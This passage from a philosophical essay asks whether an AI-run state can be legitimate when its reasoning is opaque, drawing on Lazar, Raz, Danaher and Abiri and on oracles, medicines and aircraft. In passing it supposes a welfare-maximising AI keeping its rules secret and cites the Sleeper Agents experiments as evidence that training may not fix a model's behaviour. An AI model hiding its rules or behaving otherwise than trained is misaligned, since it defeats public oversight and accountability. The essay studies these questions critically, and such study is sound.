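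Not every philosopher agrees that rightful power has to be open. Henry Sidgwick, a nineteenth-century utilitarian, thought that secrecy could make an otherwise wrong act right, and that people who believed this should keep the belief fairly quiet. An AI whose sole goal was to maximise welfare might keep its own rules secret on the same grounds, so a legislature has good reason to require openness outright.

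Lazar's argument is designed for computational systems and does not depend on there being a principle to publish. It can be set out in five steps:

1. States and companies use computational systems to govern, which means to settle, implement and enforce the rules by which an institution works.
2. High-stakes power to govern is permissible, outside extreme cases, only if those who hold it use it in the right way and have the right to hold it.
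3. It meets those standards only if the people who authorise it can determine that it does.
4. They can determine this only if those in power can explain how they reach decisions, and who makes them.
5. So those who govern through computational systems owe explanations to the whole political community.

He defines an explanation as information that lets a particular audience reach a justified understanding of a decision, not just a feeling of having understood it. He uses "procedural legitimacy" to mean using power in the right way and "proper authority" to mean having the right to hold it.

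Most of the argument depends on premise 3, the publicity requirement. To support it, Lazar imagines a town that decides to appoint 100 special constables to deal with litter. A computer picks them at random and notifies them privately, and nobody keeps a record. The next day a stranger orders a passer-by to pick up some litter that she did not drop. She cannot find out whether he is a constable. Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give the constables any authority, because their authority partly consists in people being able to know about it.

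He also compares authorising a government to giving consent. Consent counts for little if people do not know what they are consenting to, and they cannot sensibly withdraw it if they cannot tell how it is being used.

The constables are a good example, but they support only a limited conclusion. An off-duty police officer who has left her badge at home arguably still has authority, even though she can't prove it. And even if the constables have no authority, the town could fix the problem by publishing a list of their names, without anyone needing to know how they think. Applied to an AI-run government, the example supports a public record of who authorised the system to do what, but it doesn't show that citizens must be able to follow the model's reasoning.

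### What the rulers would have to explain

Lazar largely accepts that limit. He argues that a government owes explanations mainly to citizens in general, and only partly to the person subject to a decision. Its explanations must give a reasonably competent citizen what they need to judge whether power is rightful. A government need not explain every decision, provided it can do so when asked, and often it can explain the decision system as a whole instead. Lazar treats an individual right to explanation, which the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh has defended, as separate from his own argument but complementary to it.

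For the housing benefit system, his requirements would come to roughly this:

- The rules the system applied, including any changes made to turn a legal rule into code. In Australia's Robodebt scandal, an automated system sent thousands of people debt notices based on a method of averaging income that it had no business using.
- The evidence, meaning both the data on which engineers trained the model and the data it used in a case. A claimant's browsing history, for instance, should probably play no part.
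- Whether it treats like cases alike. Investigators can partly check this by changing a detail that should not matter, such as a claimant's race, and leaving the rest alone. But models are good at inferring race from other details, so the check can miss discrimination.
- How robust the decision was. If a trivial change in the data would have reversed it, or an equally accurate model would have decided the other way, the claimant's home depended on an engineer's arbitrary choice.
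- Whether the system relied on considerations that really matter. A correlation is a poor basis for deciding whether someone's debts are her own fault.
- Which people caused the outcome, and what authority each of them had. The trail should run from the decision back to the voters, and it should reveal any contractor who rewrote the law while programming it.
- The value judgements in the design, such as how many honest claimants the ministry will refuse in order to stop one fraud.

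Citizens don't need to follow the mathematics for any of this. Lazar writes that technical explanations of how inscrutable models work are "not essential" to publicity. A human judge can explain the evidence she heard, the procedure she followed and the law she applied without describing what went on in her brain. Lazar thinks institutions that use AI can give the same kind of explanation with existing technology.

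Some items on the list fit this relaxed view better than others. A ministry can document its rules, staff and contractors however opaque the model is, and it can test robustness by running the model on slightly altered claims. Showing that the model decided for the right reasons is harder. Lazar says engineers should, where possible, build models that let people see how much each feature contributed to a verdict. That may not be possible with the most inscrutable models. If so, a government using them could not supply everything on his list.

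He is also more worried about inscrutable models than the phrase "not essential" suggests. He imagines someone who bases every decision on a horoscope and, by chance, does very well. He argues that she is less self-determining than someone who makes the same choices and understands why they are right, and that a community that hands its decisions to a model no scientist understands is in a similar position. But her success is luck. If the horoscope had been right in 10,000 careful tests, following it would be much more like following a doctor. She would have a good reason for her choices, even though she still wouldn't understand why they were right.

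In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026), the legal scholar Gilad Abiri takes up work by Beckman, Hultin Rosenberg and Jebari (2024) that bears more directly on the woman's case. They argue that a public authority must be able to connect its decision to the relevant facts and the applicable rules, in terms accessible to the people affected. For example, police can fine a driver because they measured her speed, but not because she owns the kind of sports car that people who speed tend to drive.

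Machine learning often judges people by their resemblance to others. If the AI refuses a claim because the claimant resembles people who lied in the past, it has no reason specific to her, and that would be true even if the whole model were published. But all rules generalise. A savings limit treats everyone above it as able to pay rent, though some of them are not. The difference is that parliament chose the savings limit openly, and anyone can check whether a claimant is over it.

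Beckman and his co-authors would still allow governments to use opaque tools inside institutions that give reasons, on two conditions. The decision to introduce the tool must itself be public and reasoned, and appeals must go to a body that does not also use automated decisions. A state under full AI control could not meet the second condition.

### The reply that authority is a service

In *The Problem of Authority*, the legal philosopher Joseph Raz asks how anyone could be justified in subjecting their will to someone else's. His answer, the "service conception", is that authority is justified when obeying it helps people act on reasons they already have. He rejects the assumption that authority depends mainly on how rulers reach their decisions or on who gave them power.

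Suppose the AI in the imaginary state also sets safety rules for rented flats. A landlord already has good reason to protect her tenants from carbon monoxide. If following the AI's rule on boilers protects them better than using her own judgement, the AI can have authority over her about boilers, even though nobody can explain how it arrived at the rule.

Authority of this kind involves a good deal of opacity anyway. Placani (2021), in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, gives the example of a yacht club that bans inflatable water toys from its marina. The ban gives members a reason to leave the toys at home, even if they can't tell from it what is good about doing so. The board has supposedly weighed the considerations already, and its rule replaces them. A member who weighed them again every time she packed the car would lose the benefit of having a board.

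This is the strongest reply to the argument from legitimacy, because it explains how power can be rightful without visible reasoning. But Raz limited it with a second condition, that acting on the right reasons must matter more in the case at hand than deciding for oneself. Decisions about boilers meet that condition, but decisions about how a country divides its housing between young and old may not, since people could reasonably prefer to make that choice themselves even if they do it slightly worse.

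The account also requires that people be able to form reliable beliefs about whether an authority is legitimate, which brings back the problem of evidence. Placani doubts that people can often do this. What counts as acting better on the right reasons may be vague, and there may be no common scale for weighing a better decision against making one's own. A drop in poisonings can be evidence that an AI sets boiler rules well, but there is no comparable number for housing policy, because citizens disagree about what the policy is for.

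David Rondel, in *Raz on Authority and Democracy*, objects that the view cannot explain the authority of democratic decisions, which comes from the moral value of the procedure as well as from the results. Others have objected that it overlooks a special bond between rulers and the people they rule. Raz considered whether consent or membership of a community might create such a bond. Citizens could consent to an AI by voting for it, but it is hard to see how it could belong to their community.

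The service view can therefore support an opaque system that works out payments under a policy that people chose, provided someone has checked the payments. It gives much weaker support to an opaque system that chooses the policy.

### Having a part in the decision

John Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy*, asks for more than the ability to check on rulers. By "algocracy" he means a system of government in which algorithms structure and limit how people take part. He is not describing a machine that seizes power. A tax office that lets software decide whom to audit is already partly algocratic. His argument is short:

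1. Legitimate decision-making procedures must allow people to take part in them and to understand them.
2. Growing reliance on algocratic systems limits how far people can do either.
3. So relying on such systems threatens the legitimacy of public decisions.

Danaher modelled his argument on the philosopher David Estlund's argument about epistocracy, or rule by those who know best. If only good results mattered, and some people could reliably achieve them, it would seem right to give those people power. Estlund resisted this because he thought citizens are entitled to procedures justified in terms they can understand. Danaher thinks the same applies when an algorithm would get the best results. He thinks both results and procedures count, and points out that someone who cared only about accurate verdicts could defend treating witnesses cruelly to get the truth.

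Amazon's warehouses show what he is afraid of. An algorithm puts each new item wherever there is free shelf space, so unrelated products sit side by side. This is more efficient than shelving by category, and workers know what the system is for, but they can't find anything without a route from the computer. He argues that citizens need to know more than the general purpose of a system used in government. They need to be able to scrutinise the factors that make it work, though not in every detail.

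The objection to premise 1 is that today's governments don't meet its standard either. Hardly any claimant has helped calculate her housing benefit or understood all the regulations behind it. Danaher accepts that citizens already depend on experts, but sees this as a compromise they should be glad to escape if they could. That is fair, but it makes premise 1 closer to an aspiration than a requirement. Citizens also don't need to participate at every stage. They could debate and vote on how much their country should spend on housing and who should have priority, and leave the calculations to a machine. In that case premise 2 would be false for the decisions that most people want to influence.

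Removing human discretion may also make a procedure fairer. The legal scholar Tal Zarsky suggests that automation protects minorities from officials' unconscious bias, and that privileged people may dislike it partly because they expect human officials to favour them. Danaher discusses this suggestion but doesn't endorse it, since programmers can build their own biases into software. He concedes, though, that lost participation has to be weighed against better outcomes and fairer treatment, so he does not recommend dismantling the systems.

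His doubts about the remedies are harder to answer. Even if the law allowed only systems that humans could interpret, most citizens could not interpret them and would depend on the few people who could, which is rule by experts again. He argues that giving everyone an AI assistant to explain the government's AI would not solve this, because few people could build their own and the rest would have to rely on those who did.

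A state could reduce this dependence by publishing the choices it faces in ordinary terms, such as the number of honest claimants refused for each fraud prevented, and letting people vote on them. Citizens would then take part in the decision even if they could not have built the system that carried it out. But they would need independent experts to check the ministry's numbers.

### What demands for reasons can cost

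Even people who want governments to give public reasons should worry about the side effects. The philosopher Onora O'Neill argued in her 2002 Reith Lectures that people who know the public will read everything they write tend to become evasive and offer acceptable reasons in place of their real ones. C. Thi Nguyen argues in *Transparency is Surveillance* that the damage can go further, because experts who must justify themselves to non-experts may start doing only what non-experts can understand, and so stop using much of their expertise.

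His example is Charity Navigator, which rates charities for donors. For years it judged them mainly by how little they spent on overheads such as staff and offices, a public measure that sounds sensible and is easy to understand. But charities competed to cut these costs until some had too few workers to do their jobs well.

Something similar could happen to the housing system. Suppose it predicts evictions by combining 40 weak signs, including irregular pay and late utility bills, and sends help early. If parliament insists on a reason that any voter can follow, the ministry might replace all 40 signs with just one, unpaid rent. Help would then reach families later, after their landlords had lost patience.

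Nguyen still thinks transparency is usually appropriate for political leaders, because power corrupts, and he separates experts from officials who are supposed to act as proxies for the public. An AI that runs a state may be doing both jobs. His argument gives some reason to exempt it from public inspection when it estimates the risk of an eviction, as an expert would, but very little when it decides whose eviction matters most, because then it is acting for the public. He also argues that disclosure to other experts distorts less than disclosure to the public, because experts can follow the real reasons.

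Disclosure can also help people game the rules. If the ministry reveals that its fraud filter looks for bank accounts less than 90 days old, fraudsters will use older ones. Governments often give this as their reason for secrecy. Danielle Citron and Frank Pasquale, two legal scholars whom Danaher discusses, dismissed this worry about credit scoring because they saw no credible evidence for it. They may be right about credit scores, but it would be rash to assume the same of every fraud filter.

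The objection applies to some disclosures much more than others. A savings limit defines who is entitled to benefits. Publishing it helps honest people comply, and someone who stays under the limit to qualify has usually followed the rule. The age of a bank account doesn't affect entitlement and is useful only as a clue. A government can publish all its conditions for benefits and keep some clues secret. Police do roughly the same when they announce that they will raid the mafia but not when.

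Lazar proposes explaining what remains secret to the people's representatives behind closed doors. A country's armed forces, for example, should explain their AI-assisted decisions to the elected politicians who oversee them, though not to the enemy. This is a good solution where the politicians are independent of the government and have the time and technical help to understand what they hear. It would be much less useful in the Emirates, where parliament is mainly advisory.

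### Principles that citizens write

Gilad Abiri's *Public Constitutional AI* (2024) proposes a way to make an AI's rule more public without making every calculation visible. It starts from Constitutional AI, a method developed by Anthropic, the maker of Claude, in which engineers write a set of principles and train the model to give answers that fit them. Abiri objects that a private company has no standing to write these principles for everyone else. He wants citizens to draft them through public hearings, citizens' assemblies and online consultations, and he wants governments to require, or strongly encourage, their use in training every frontier model in their territory, whether a ministry or a company runs it.

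He describes this as a response to two deficits. The first is opacity, which can affect both the system's general rules and its individual decisions. The second is that AI does not belong to any political community or share in the arguments by which a community governs itself. Citizens who had written the principles would know the system's general rules and have reason to regard them as their own. Having a say in the system's goals would go some way towards the participation Danaher wants.

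But Abiri admits that a constitution does little to explain individual decisions, and that the reasoning behind them would often remain inscrutable. He also calls his proposal a thought experiment, because it assumes that AI will transform power relations in society and that constitutional training works as its developers say. The second assumption matters here because publishing the principles only tells people how the system is supposed to behave, and the Sleeper Agents experiments suggest that training may not make a model behave as intended.

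Abiri's later article proposes alternatives to explaining every output. A government could publish stable principles for the system, send a short, plain-language letter with any decision that has serious consequences, and give people a predictable way to have someone review a decision. Abiri recommends these measures because they help people recognise power as justified, and he uses "legitimacy" to mean the widespread belief that it is.

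In *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, Stone and Mittelstadt (2024) criticise calling a system legitimate because people believe it is. Such beliefs can be mistaken, as they were about Enron, which had a fine reputation until its misconduct came out. They think mistakes are especially likely with automated systems, which people depend on every day, wrongly see as objective and often cannot examine. A citizens' assembly might persuade everybody to accept an AI that ignored the principles the assembly wrote. If those principles were binding, however, the assembly would be a form of democratic authorisation, which Stone and Mittelstadt cautiously regard as the most promising basis for a real right to use such systems.

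Public principles can replace visible reasoning only if someone can compare them with what the system does. Suppose citizens adopt the principle that claimants in every district must wait about the same time for a decision. If the AI decides claims three weeks late in districts that vote for the opposition, a table of waiting times will show the delay, even to people who don't understand the model. In this case, comparing the results with the principle achieves most of what inspection would have.

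Now suppose citizens write that the system must give fair weight to each claimant's circumstances. Either refusing or granting the woman's claim might fit this principle. She can cite it in her appeal, but she can't tell whether the system followed it. Citizens could replace it with a more exact rule, such as a savings limit with six listed exceptions, but that would be ordinary benefit law, which a much simpler program could apply. Human constitutions are also full of vague phrases. They can work because judges have to explain in writing what the phrases require in each case, and other people can then dispute those explanations.

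## The reply that people already rely on authorities they cannot inspect

Anyone who objects to an AI ruler because they cannot inspect its reasoning has to explain why they accept so much else that they cannot inspect. Believers have followed oracles and scriptures for thousands of years. Patients take pills without knowing the chemistry, and voters cannot see a minister's thoughts.

This reply has a weak form and a strong one, and people often shift from one to the other. The weak form is only that people commonly rely on authorities they cannot inspect. The strong form is that this reliance is also often reasonable, so nobody should hold an AI to a higher standard than the authorities people already accept.

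The weak form cannot justify anything by itself. European doctors bled their patients for about two thousand years, and most patients accepted it. In the 1830s the Paris physician Pierre Louis compared the outcomes for 77 people with pneumonia. Of those bled in the first four days, 44 per cent died, against 25 per cent of those bled later. His sample was small, but it was better evidence than the treatment's long popularity. Doctors could also readily explain bloodletting in detail, as a way to restore the balance of the body's four humours.

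The weak form still has one use. If people cannot avoid relying on things they cannot inspect, nobody could follow the rule "never rely on what you cannot inspect", and a critic of AI needs a better one. Finding it means looking at particular cases and asking what people could check and what happened when the authority was wrong.

### The Zande poison oracle

The anthropologist Edward Evans-Pritchard lived among the Azande of central Africa in the late 1920s. When they needed to know whether a man had committed adultery or a neighbour was bewitching them, they asked a poison called *benge*. The Pitt Rivers Museum's *Consulting the Zande benge oracle* describes it as a strychnine-type poison from the root of a creeper, and as the highest authority in Zande matters. An operator poured it into a chicken's beak while a questioner told the poison to kill the chicken if the man was guilty and spare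 it if he was not. They then dosed a second chicken with the terms reversed, so that survival meant guilt. If both chickens died or both lived, there was no verdict.

Evans-Pritchard kept a supply of the poison that the Azande used as an oracle, and he followed the oracle's decisions in his own household. In *Witchcraft, Oracles and Magic among the Azande* (1937), he wrote that he found this "as satisfactory a way of running my home and affairs as any other". His account is especially useful to defenders of opaque authority because he did not believe in the witches that the oracle was used to identify.

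The second chicken is a real check because it cancels the poison's bias towards killing. Suppose the poison kills 70 per cent of chickens, whatever the question. A test with one chicken would convict 70 per cent of the accused. With two chickens, the chance that the first dies and the second lives is 0.7 × 0.3, or 21 per cent, and the chance of the reverse is the same. The remaining 58 per cent of consultations produce no verdict. Mathematicians use the same method to get fair results from a biased coin. But the verdict would still be random, so it would give no information about who has committed adultery.

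The oracle may have suited Evans-Pritchard so well because the answers to many household questions, such as whether to set out on a journey today or tomorrow, don't matter much. The household mainly needs something to settle them. A coin toss does that well, but it would be a terrible way to decide whether a woman claiming housing benefit had lied about her savings.

The Azande knew that the oracle sometimes went wrong, but they explained its failures by saying that someone had gathered the wrong kind of poison or broken a taboo, or that a witch had interfered. These explanations fit their beliefs and could excuse almost any failure. A better check would be to ask questions with known answers. The anthropologist David Zeitlyn's *Spiders In and Out of Court* describes something similar among the Mambila of Cameroon, who divine by watching how a spider or land crab disturbs a set of leaf cards.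 Learners ask it things like "Will I eat maize porridge today?" and wait to see. A crab that answers such questions correctly might still be useless on witchcraft, where nobody ever finds out the right answer. Officials who test an AI only on the claims that are easiest to check likewise can't tell whether it is reliable on the others.

Zande litigants could also appeal, all the way up to the king's oracle. But the king's oracle was the same poison, used in the same way. It ended disputes because it had the king's authority, which Evans-Pritchard thought discouraged people from challenging its verdicts. Zeitlyn adds that one family might learn from its oracle that witchcraft had killed a relative, while another family learned that the same man was a witch and that their own vengeance magic had killed him. Only the king and his princes, who ruled through the oracles, heard both verdicts and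 so had evidence that the system contradicted itself. They did not discuss the verdicts.

This matters much more when an oracle's verdict can send someone to prison than when a household is choosing a day to travel. When Zeitlyn did his fieldwork in the 1980s, Mambila diviners appeared as prosecution witnesses in Cameroon's state courts, which sentenced people convicted of witchcraft to between six months and ten years in prison. Several people from the village he studied spent more than a year in custody before a court acquitted them.

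In *Understanding a Primitive Society* (1964), the philosopher Peter Winch argued that the oracle should not be treated as a failed scientific instrument, because the Azande did not offer its verdicts as hypotheses. He thought that an outsider who presses them on contradictions that don't trouble them has misunderstood what they are doing. He may be right about what a consultation meant to them. But whether a man slept with his neighbour's wife is an ordinary fact, and if he had not, it was unjust to make him pay compensation.

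### The Nechung oracle

The Nechung oracle is a closer precedent for AI in government because a state uses it. The oracle is a monk who goes into a trance in which, Tibetans believe, the protector deity Dorje Drakden speaks through him. *The Nechung Oracle and the Construction of Identity in the Tibetan Diaspora* (Pema Choedon, 2021) traces the practice to the seventeenth century. The Tibetan government in exile still consults the oracle twice a year, and the Dalai Lama seven or eight times.

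In his autobiography, *Freedom in Exile*, the current Dalai Lama describes a consultation, in a passage reprinted by the monastery Nechung Dorje Drayang Ling. The medium wears more than 70 pounds of robes, flags and ornaments. Monks chant to horns and drums. As the trance deepens, assistants tie on a helmet weighing another 30 pounds. The medium dances with a sword, answers the Dalai Lama's questions, then takes questions from members of the government and collapses. Another monk writes down the answers.

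The Dalai Lama gives two reasons for listening to the oracle. The first is that, over many consultations, he writes, time has proved its answer correct on every occasion. The second is that he does not rely on the oracle alone, but also consults his cabinet and his conscience. He calls the gods his "upper house" and the cabinet his lower one. That is a sensible way to use an adviser nobody can inspect, and a government could use an AI in the same way.

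The record is harder to assess. In 1904 a British force invaded Tibet and killed hundreds of Tibetans at Guru. The British official Charles Bell recorded an account that the medium had told the government to send soldiers but not to let them fire their rifles. Dorje Shugden History's *Did the 13th Dalai Lama Ban Dorje Shugden?* quotes the passage. The site has a religious quarrel with Nechung, but the words are Bell's. The Tibetan writer Jamyang Norbu says instead that the medium promised the help of heavenly armies. Early Tibet's *British Barbarians, Tibetan Prophecies* (2010) reports that the medium fled Lhasa with the Dalai Lama and, in trance, lamented that the invasion had broken his heart.

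The government responded to the failure by dismissing the medium, though the Dalai Lama of the time later reinstated him. People also told Bell that a dead lama, reborn as a devil, had put the bad advice into the medium's mind. Pitt Rivers Museum's *Nechung Oracle Lobsang Namgyal* reproduces an old British entry on a medium who lost his rank in 1934 over mistakes with the previous Dalai Lama's medicine, though the entry may confuse two men. So mediums could lose their jobs, but people blamed the medium or the devil, and the oracle kept its standing. A ministry would make the same mistake if it sacked a project manager after each disaster and never checked whether its AI worked.

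Even the oracle's most famous success is unclear. In March 1959 it told the Dalai Lama to leave Lhasa, the medium drew a map of the route, and he reached India safely. But his autobiography records that a few days earlier the oracle had told him to stay and keep talking to the Chinese. Perhaps both answers were right at the time. Someone scoring the oracle would need to decide in advance whether such answers can both count as right, and would need a list of everything it had been asked. No such list is public. The Los Angeles Times (1989) reported that most of the advice was closely guarded, and Choedon writes that the exile government still does not usually publish its consultations. The Dalai Lama doubts that science could settle the matter, though he hopes somebody will try.

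### What believers say for themselves

Many religious believers would object to their faith being cited as an example of blind trust. The First Vatican Council declared in 1870 that the assent of faith is "by no means a blind movement of the mind". Catholic theologians have long offered historical and philosophical grounds for faith, while the Dalai Lama appeals to experience.

Choedon asked 68 Tibetans in exile, mostly in India, about the Nechung oracle, and 52 said they believed in it. Forty-two saw the oracle as the protector of the Dalai Lama and of Tibet, 12 valued it as traditional culture, and four believed because the Dalai Lama does. Fourteen thought its pronouncements were reliable and pointed to the Dalai Lama's escape from Tibet in 1959. The sample was too small and informal to represent all exiles.

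Some of these reasons could apply to an AI-run government. It could build up a record, and people could accept it because someone they trust vouched for it. But it would not be an ancient tradition that holds an exiled people together. One of Choedon's respondents said they appreciated the oracle "in more of a traditional, cultural way" than as a means of making decisions. Someone who values an oracle that way barely relies on it, so the example does little to support relying on a machine.

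People can also accept an oracle as a guide without wanting it in government. One young man who believed that possession was real, and had watched his uncle consult a local oracle about an illness, still thought it "absolutely ridiculous" for a government to consult one. Another respondent asked what use parliament was if the administration consulted Nechung. In 2017 Tenpa Yarphel, a monk and member of the exile parliament, said much the same in the chamber and mocked the medium's voice. Protesters in India waved black cloth at him to mark him as a demon, and others in Toronto demanded his resignation. He was free to disagree, but most people would rather not face that kind of reaction.

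The comparison with religion can also be an insult. The Living Library's *The Cathedral of Computation*, an extract from an essay in The Atlantic, complains that people worship algorithms and live in a "computational theocracy". Psychologists could study whether religious habits of mind make people readier to accept AI, but their findings would not settle whether people should accept it.

### Experts, medicines and aircraft

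Reliance on experts is a much better case for the strong form, because philosophers have explained why it can be reasonable. John Hardwig argued in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) that if a patient has good reason to think her doctor has good reason to believe that her kidneys are failing, she has good reason to believe it too, even if she hasn't seen the evidence and couldn't understand it. Scientists are in the same position. Hardwig discussed a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have carried out the whole experiment alone or checked every part of it. He concluded that rationality "sometimes consists in refusing to think for oneself".

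A defender of AI government might use Hardwig's argument, but it requires somebody to have good reasons for the judgment that others rely on. A patient who doesn't know why her kidneys are failing can rely on a doctor who does. When an inscrutable model refuses a housing claim, there may be nobody who knows why. A defender can repair the argument by adding an auditor who has rechecked a sample of the claims and has good reason to think the model accurate. The claimant can then reasonably rely on the auditor. But this makes the auditor the expert, so a government that keeps auditors out cannot use the argument.

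Patients also have ways of choosing between experts without understanding their reasoning. They can get a second opinion, check whether a doctor has a licence, or notice that other doctors disagree. A second opinion helps because the second doctor might see what the first one missed. Asking the same model again, or another model trained on the same data, helps less because the second answer is more likely to contain the same mistakes.

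Medicine offers clear examples of people reasonably relying on something they don't understand. Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, but the pharmacologist John Vane didn't show how it works until 1971. In the meantime, people were right to take it because it relieved their headaches. Since 1962, American law has required drug makers to show in well-controlled studies that a new drug is effective, but it does not require them to explain how the drug works.

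The same history shows how narrow this kind of evidence is. Thalidomide was an effective sedative, and doctors gave it to pregnant women in the late 1950s for morning sickness. Roughly 10,000 babies were born with severe defects. Nobody could have learned what the drug would do to a foetus from its good record with sleepless adults. A drug also stays the same from one packet to the next, whereas an AI's developers may update it every few months. A government that replaces its benefit model can't use the old model's results to show that the new one works.

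Aircraft are a closer comparison still, since software helps to fly them. In October 2018 Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max, crashed, killing all 189 people on board. Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, explain that an automatic system meant to keep the aircraft stable depended heavily on one sensor. When the sensor failed, the system pushed the nose down. A second 737 Max crashed in Ethiopia five months later, and regulators around the world grounded the fleet. The passengers had reasonably relied on inspectors to check what they could not, but the American regulator had left much of the checking to Boeing's own staff.

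Some people think relying on AI requires more trust than relying on any of these authorities. Santiago Ramos, an editor at the online magazine Wisdom of Crowds, argued in early 2024 that people trust science because others can test its claims, whereas it is very hard or impossible to retrace how an AI reached its output. He took the idea from Henry Kissinger, Eric Schmidt and Daniel Huttenlocher, who wrote that each step of Enlightenment science could be repeated and tested. Ramos feared that leaders would consult machines much as ancient kings consulted oracles.

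He has found a real difference, but retracing a decision can mean either repeating the calculation or understanding the reasons behind it. Engineers who have the model and a record of its inputs can often repeat the calculation, which nobody can do with a minister's brain, but they may still be unable to translate it into reasons. A result can also be testable even when nobody understands how it was reached. If an AI proposes a drug for reasons no chemist understands, a trial can show whether the drug works. So AI does not always need more trust than science, but it does when the result is also hard to test, as it often is with housing policy.

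### Whether officials' minds are any clearer

Human institutions were opaque long before AI, as Bryson and Tshilidzi Marwala of the United Nations University both accept, though Marwala thinks AI's opacity is deeper. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018) build the philosophical version of the strong form of the reply on this point. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, they argue that critics demand more openness from algorithms than any human official could provide, because they overestimate how open humans are.

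Officials can usually give reasons for their decisions, but those reasons may not be what moved them. Zerilli and colleagues quote a researcher who thinks much human decision-making depends on the first few seconds, so that a well-groomed young applicant has a better chance of a loan than an unshaven one. The loan officer will cite income and risk, and may sincerely believe that they determined the decision.

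An experiment by Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005) shows how easily this happens. They asked 120 people to choose the more attractive of two faces in photographs. On some trials, they used sleight of hand to give people the photograph they had rejected, then asked them to explain their choice. People missed most of the switches and readily described what they liked about a face they had not chosen.

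Zerilli and colleagues support a right to have algorithmic decisions explained, but they dispute what kind of explanation is owed. Following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, they distinguish explaining a thing by its physics, by its design, or by beliefs and desires. Saying that Mary stays at home on Saturday because she is saving for a house explains her choice without describing her neurons. Judges and officials also explain their decisions by beliefs and desires. They think algorithms should be explained in the same way and in no more depth, and that demands to see a system's "innards" set a standard no human has ever met.

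In 2018 a committee of the UK's House of Lords said that no AI with a substantial impact on someone's life should go into use unless it could give a full and satisfactory explanation of its decisions. Zerilli and colleagues reply that this higher standard could keep the best systems out of the areas where they would help most. Suppose the imaginary state decides a million claims a year, and an explainable model gets 5 per cent of them wrong while an inscrutable one gets 3 per cent wrong. Insisting on the explainable model would mean 50,000 wrong decisions a year instead of 30,000.

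That is a strong argument, but the comparison leaves out errors that are corrected after the decision. If claimants can understand the explainable model's decisions, they may get half of its errors corrected, which leaves 25,000. If they can get only a tenth of the inscrutable model's errors corrected, 27,000 remain, so the less accurate model ends up with fewer errors. Other figures could reverse that result. The argument also assumes that the inscrutable model is more accurate. The Psychologist, discussing research that made a similar case, points out that much depends on the words "yet more accurate" and that somebody has to provide evidence for them.

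Günther and Kasirzadeh defend the double standard, partly by appeal to the Lion Air crash. Described in terms of beliefs and desires, the aircraft's software "believed" that the nose was too high and "decided" to push it down. This is true in a way, but it would not help an engineer prevent the next crash, because she needs to know that the design depended on one sensor. People also look for a physical cause when a person malfunctions, as when a neurological disorder makes a patient shout obscenities. But engineers can examine software far more easily than doctors can examine a brain, and can redesign it. Günther and Kasirzadeh conclude that people are more responsible for what their algorithms do than for what other people do, and should hold the algorithms to a higher standard by default.

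Their second argument is that some systems have no reasons that anyone could report. An image classifier might recognise a dog partly by taking the seventh power of one pixel's value and dividing it by the cube of another's. No ordinary belief about dogs corresponds to that, and a simplified account may not match what the system did. They recommend explaining such systems by their design instead. I doubt this would help the woman whose claim was refused, since a description of the network's layers would not tell her why. If nobody can give a reason for a refusal, perhaps the ministry should not use that model to refuse claims.

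In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Scott Hill accepts for the sake of argument that humans and AI are equally opaque, but says they differ in what is hidden. Human minds evolved slowly and in similar surroundings, so they resemble one another and go wrong in familiar ways. AI systems change quickly, and their makers train them on different data for different purposes. Hill's extreme example is an AI that turns the universe into paper clips because it interprets its instructions strangely, which no human official would do. He also gives the more ordinary example of discrimination. People will continue to be racist in predictable ways, but an AI may be racist in new ways that nobody thinks to look for.

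Hill is right that familiarity makes human opacity safer, though calling it relatively safe understates the danger, since human rulers have starved and murdered millions. Over centuries, governments have learned how officials fail and have responded with laws against bribery, term limits and rules that stop judges from hearing their relatives' cases. Nobody has had time to learn how a new AI fails, so asking for more evidence about it is not a double standard. Hill says this difference between humans and AI would disappear if there were a single kind of AI that changed slowly and that people had watched for a long time. The case for extra scrutiny should therefore weaken as a stable system builds up a record.

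### Six points of comparison

These authorities are all opaque in some way, so knowing that an authority is opaque doesn't help much in deciding whether to rely on it. The table compares them on six other points, with the imaginary state's AI in the last column.

| | Nechung oracle | Approved medicine | Human minister | AI-run government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can people refuse? | The government can ignore the advice | Usually | No, but they can appeal or vote | Only by giving up the benefit |
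| Can it coerce? | Only through a government that follows it | Rarely, and only if a law compels treatment | Yes | Yes |
| Track record | Mostly secret, with known failures | Controlled trials and later monitoring | Public, but hard to separate from luck | Measurable for claims, slow and disputed for policy |
| Independent checks | Other advisers, but no test of accuracy | Regulators and rival researchers | Parliament, courts, auditors and the press | Possible, if those in control allow them |
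| Who answers for it? | The medium, and leaders who take the advice | Maker, regulator and prescriber | The minister | Officials who can overrule it; nobody under full AI control |
| Reach of one error | One decision, which may be a war | One patient, or everyone who takes a bad drug | One case, or the whole country | Every similar claim |

Some arithmetic illustrates the last row. If 100 officials shared the imaginary state's 1,000,000 annual claims equally, each would decide 10,000. If 2 per cent of claimants keep their savings in a joint account, an official who wrongly counts the whole account against them would make 200 mistakes a year, while an AI that decided every claim with the same misunderstanding would make 20,000. But engineers can correct the AI's error for everyone at once, while the official's may survive for years because her colleagues never see it. A minister who writes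 a bad rule can also affect the whole country, as Australia's Robodebt scandal showed, so the number of people affected sets an AI apart from a caseworker more than from a minister.

The comparison with an oracle is strongest when an AI only advises. The Dalai Lama listens to the Nechung oracle, asks his cabinet and then decides, and people can blame him if he decides badly. The comparison does not support letting an AI make the decision itself.

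The comparison with medicine holds for routine work. An AI that applies a savings limit is doing a narrow job whose results somebody can check, so citizens could reasonably rely on it without understanding it, as people relied on aspirin. The AI would need independent testing, retesting after each update, and someone liable for any harm it does. But citizens would not have a patient's freedom to refuse. When a state makes vaccination compulsory, trials must have shown that the vaccine works, and a legislature must have decided that the state may require it. Trial results cannot replace the legislature's decision, and an AI would need the same authorization however accurate it was.

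Ministers are the best comparison for the power to set policy, since they too are opaque, can coerce people and can harm a whole country at once. But the comparison fails on accountability, because a minister knows she can lose her job, her reputation or her liberty. The state keeps that protection if a minister can overrule the AI and is held accountable in practice for what it does. Full AI control removes the protection, and the fact that nobody can read a minister's mind either does not make up for the loss.

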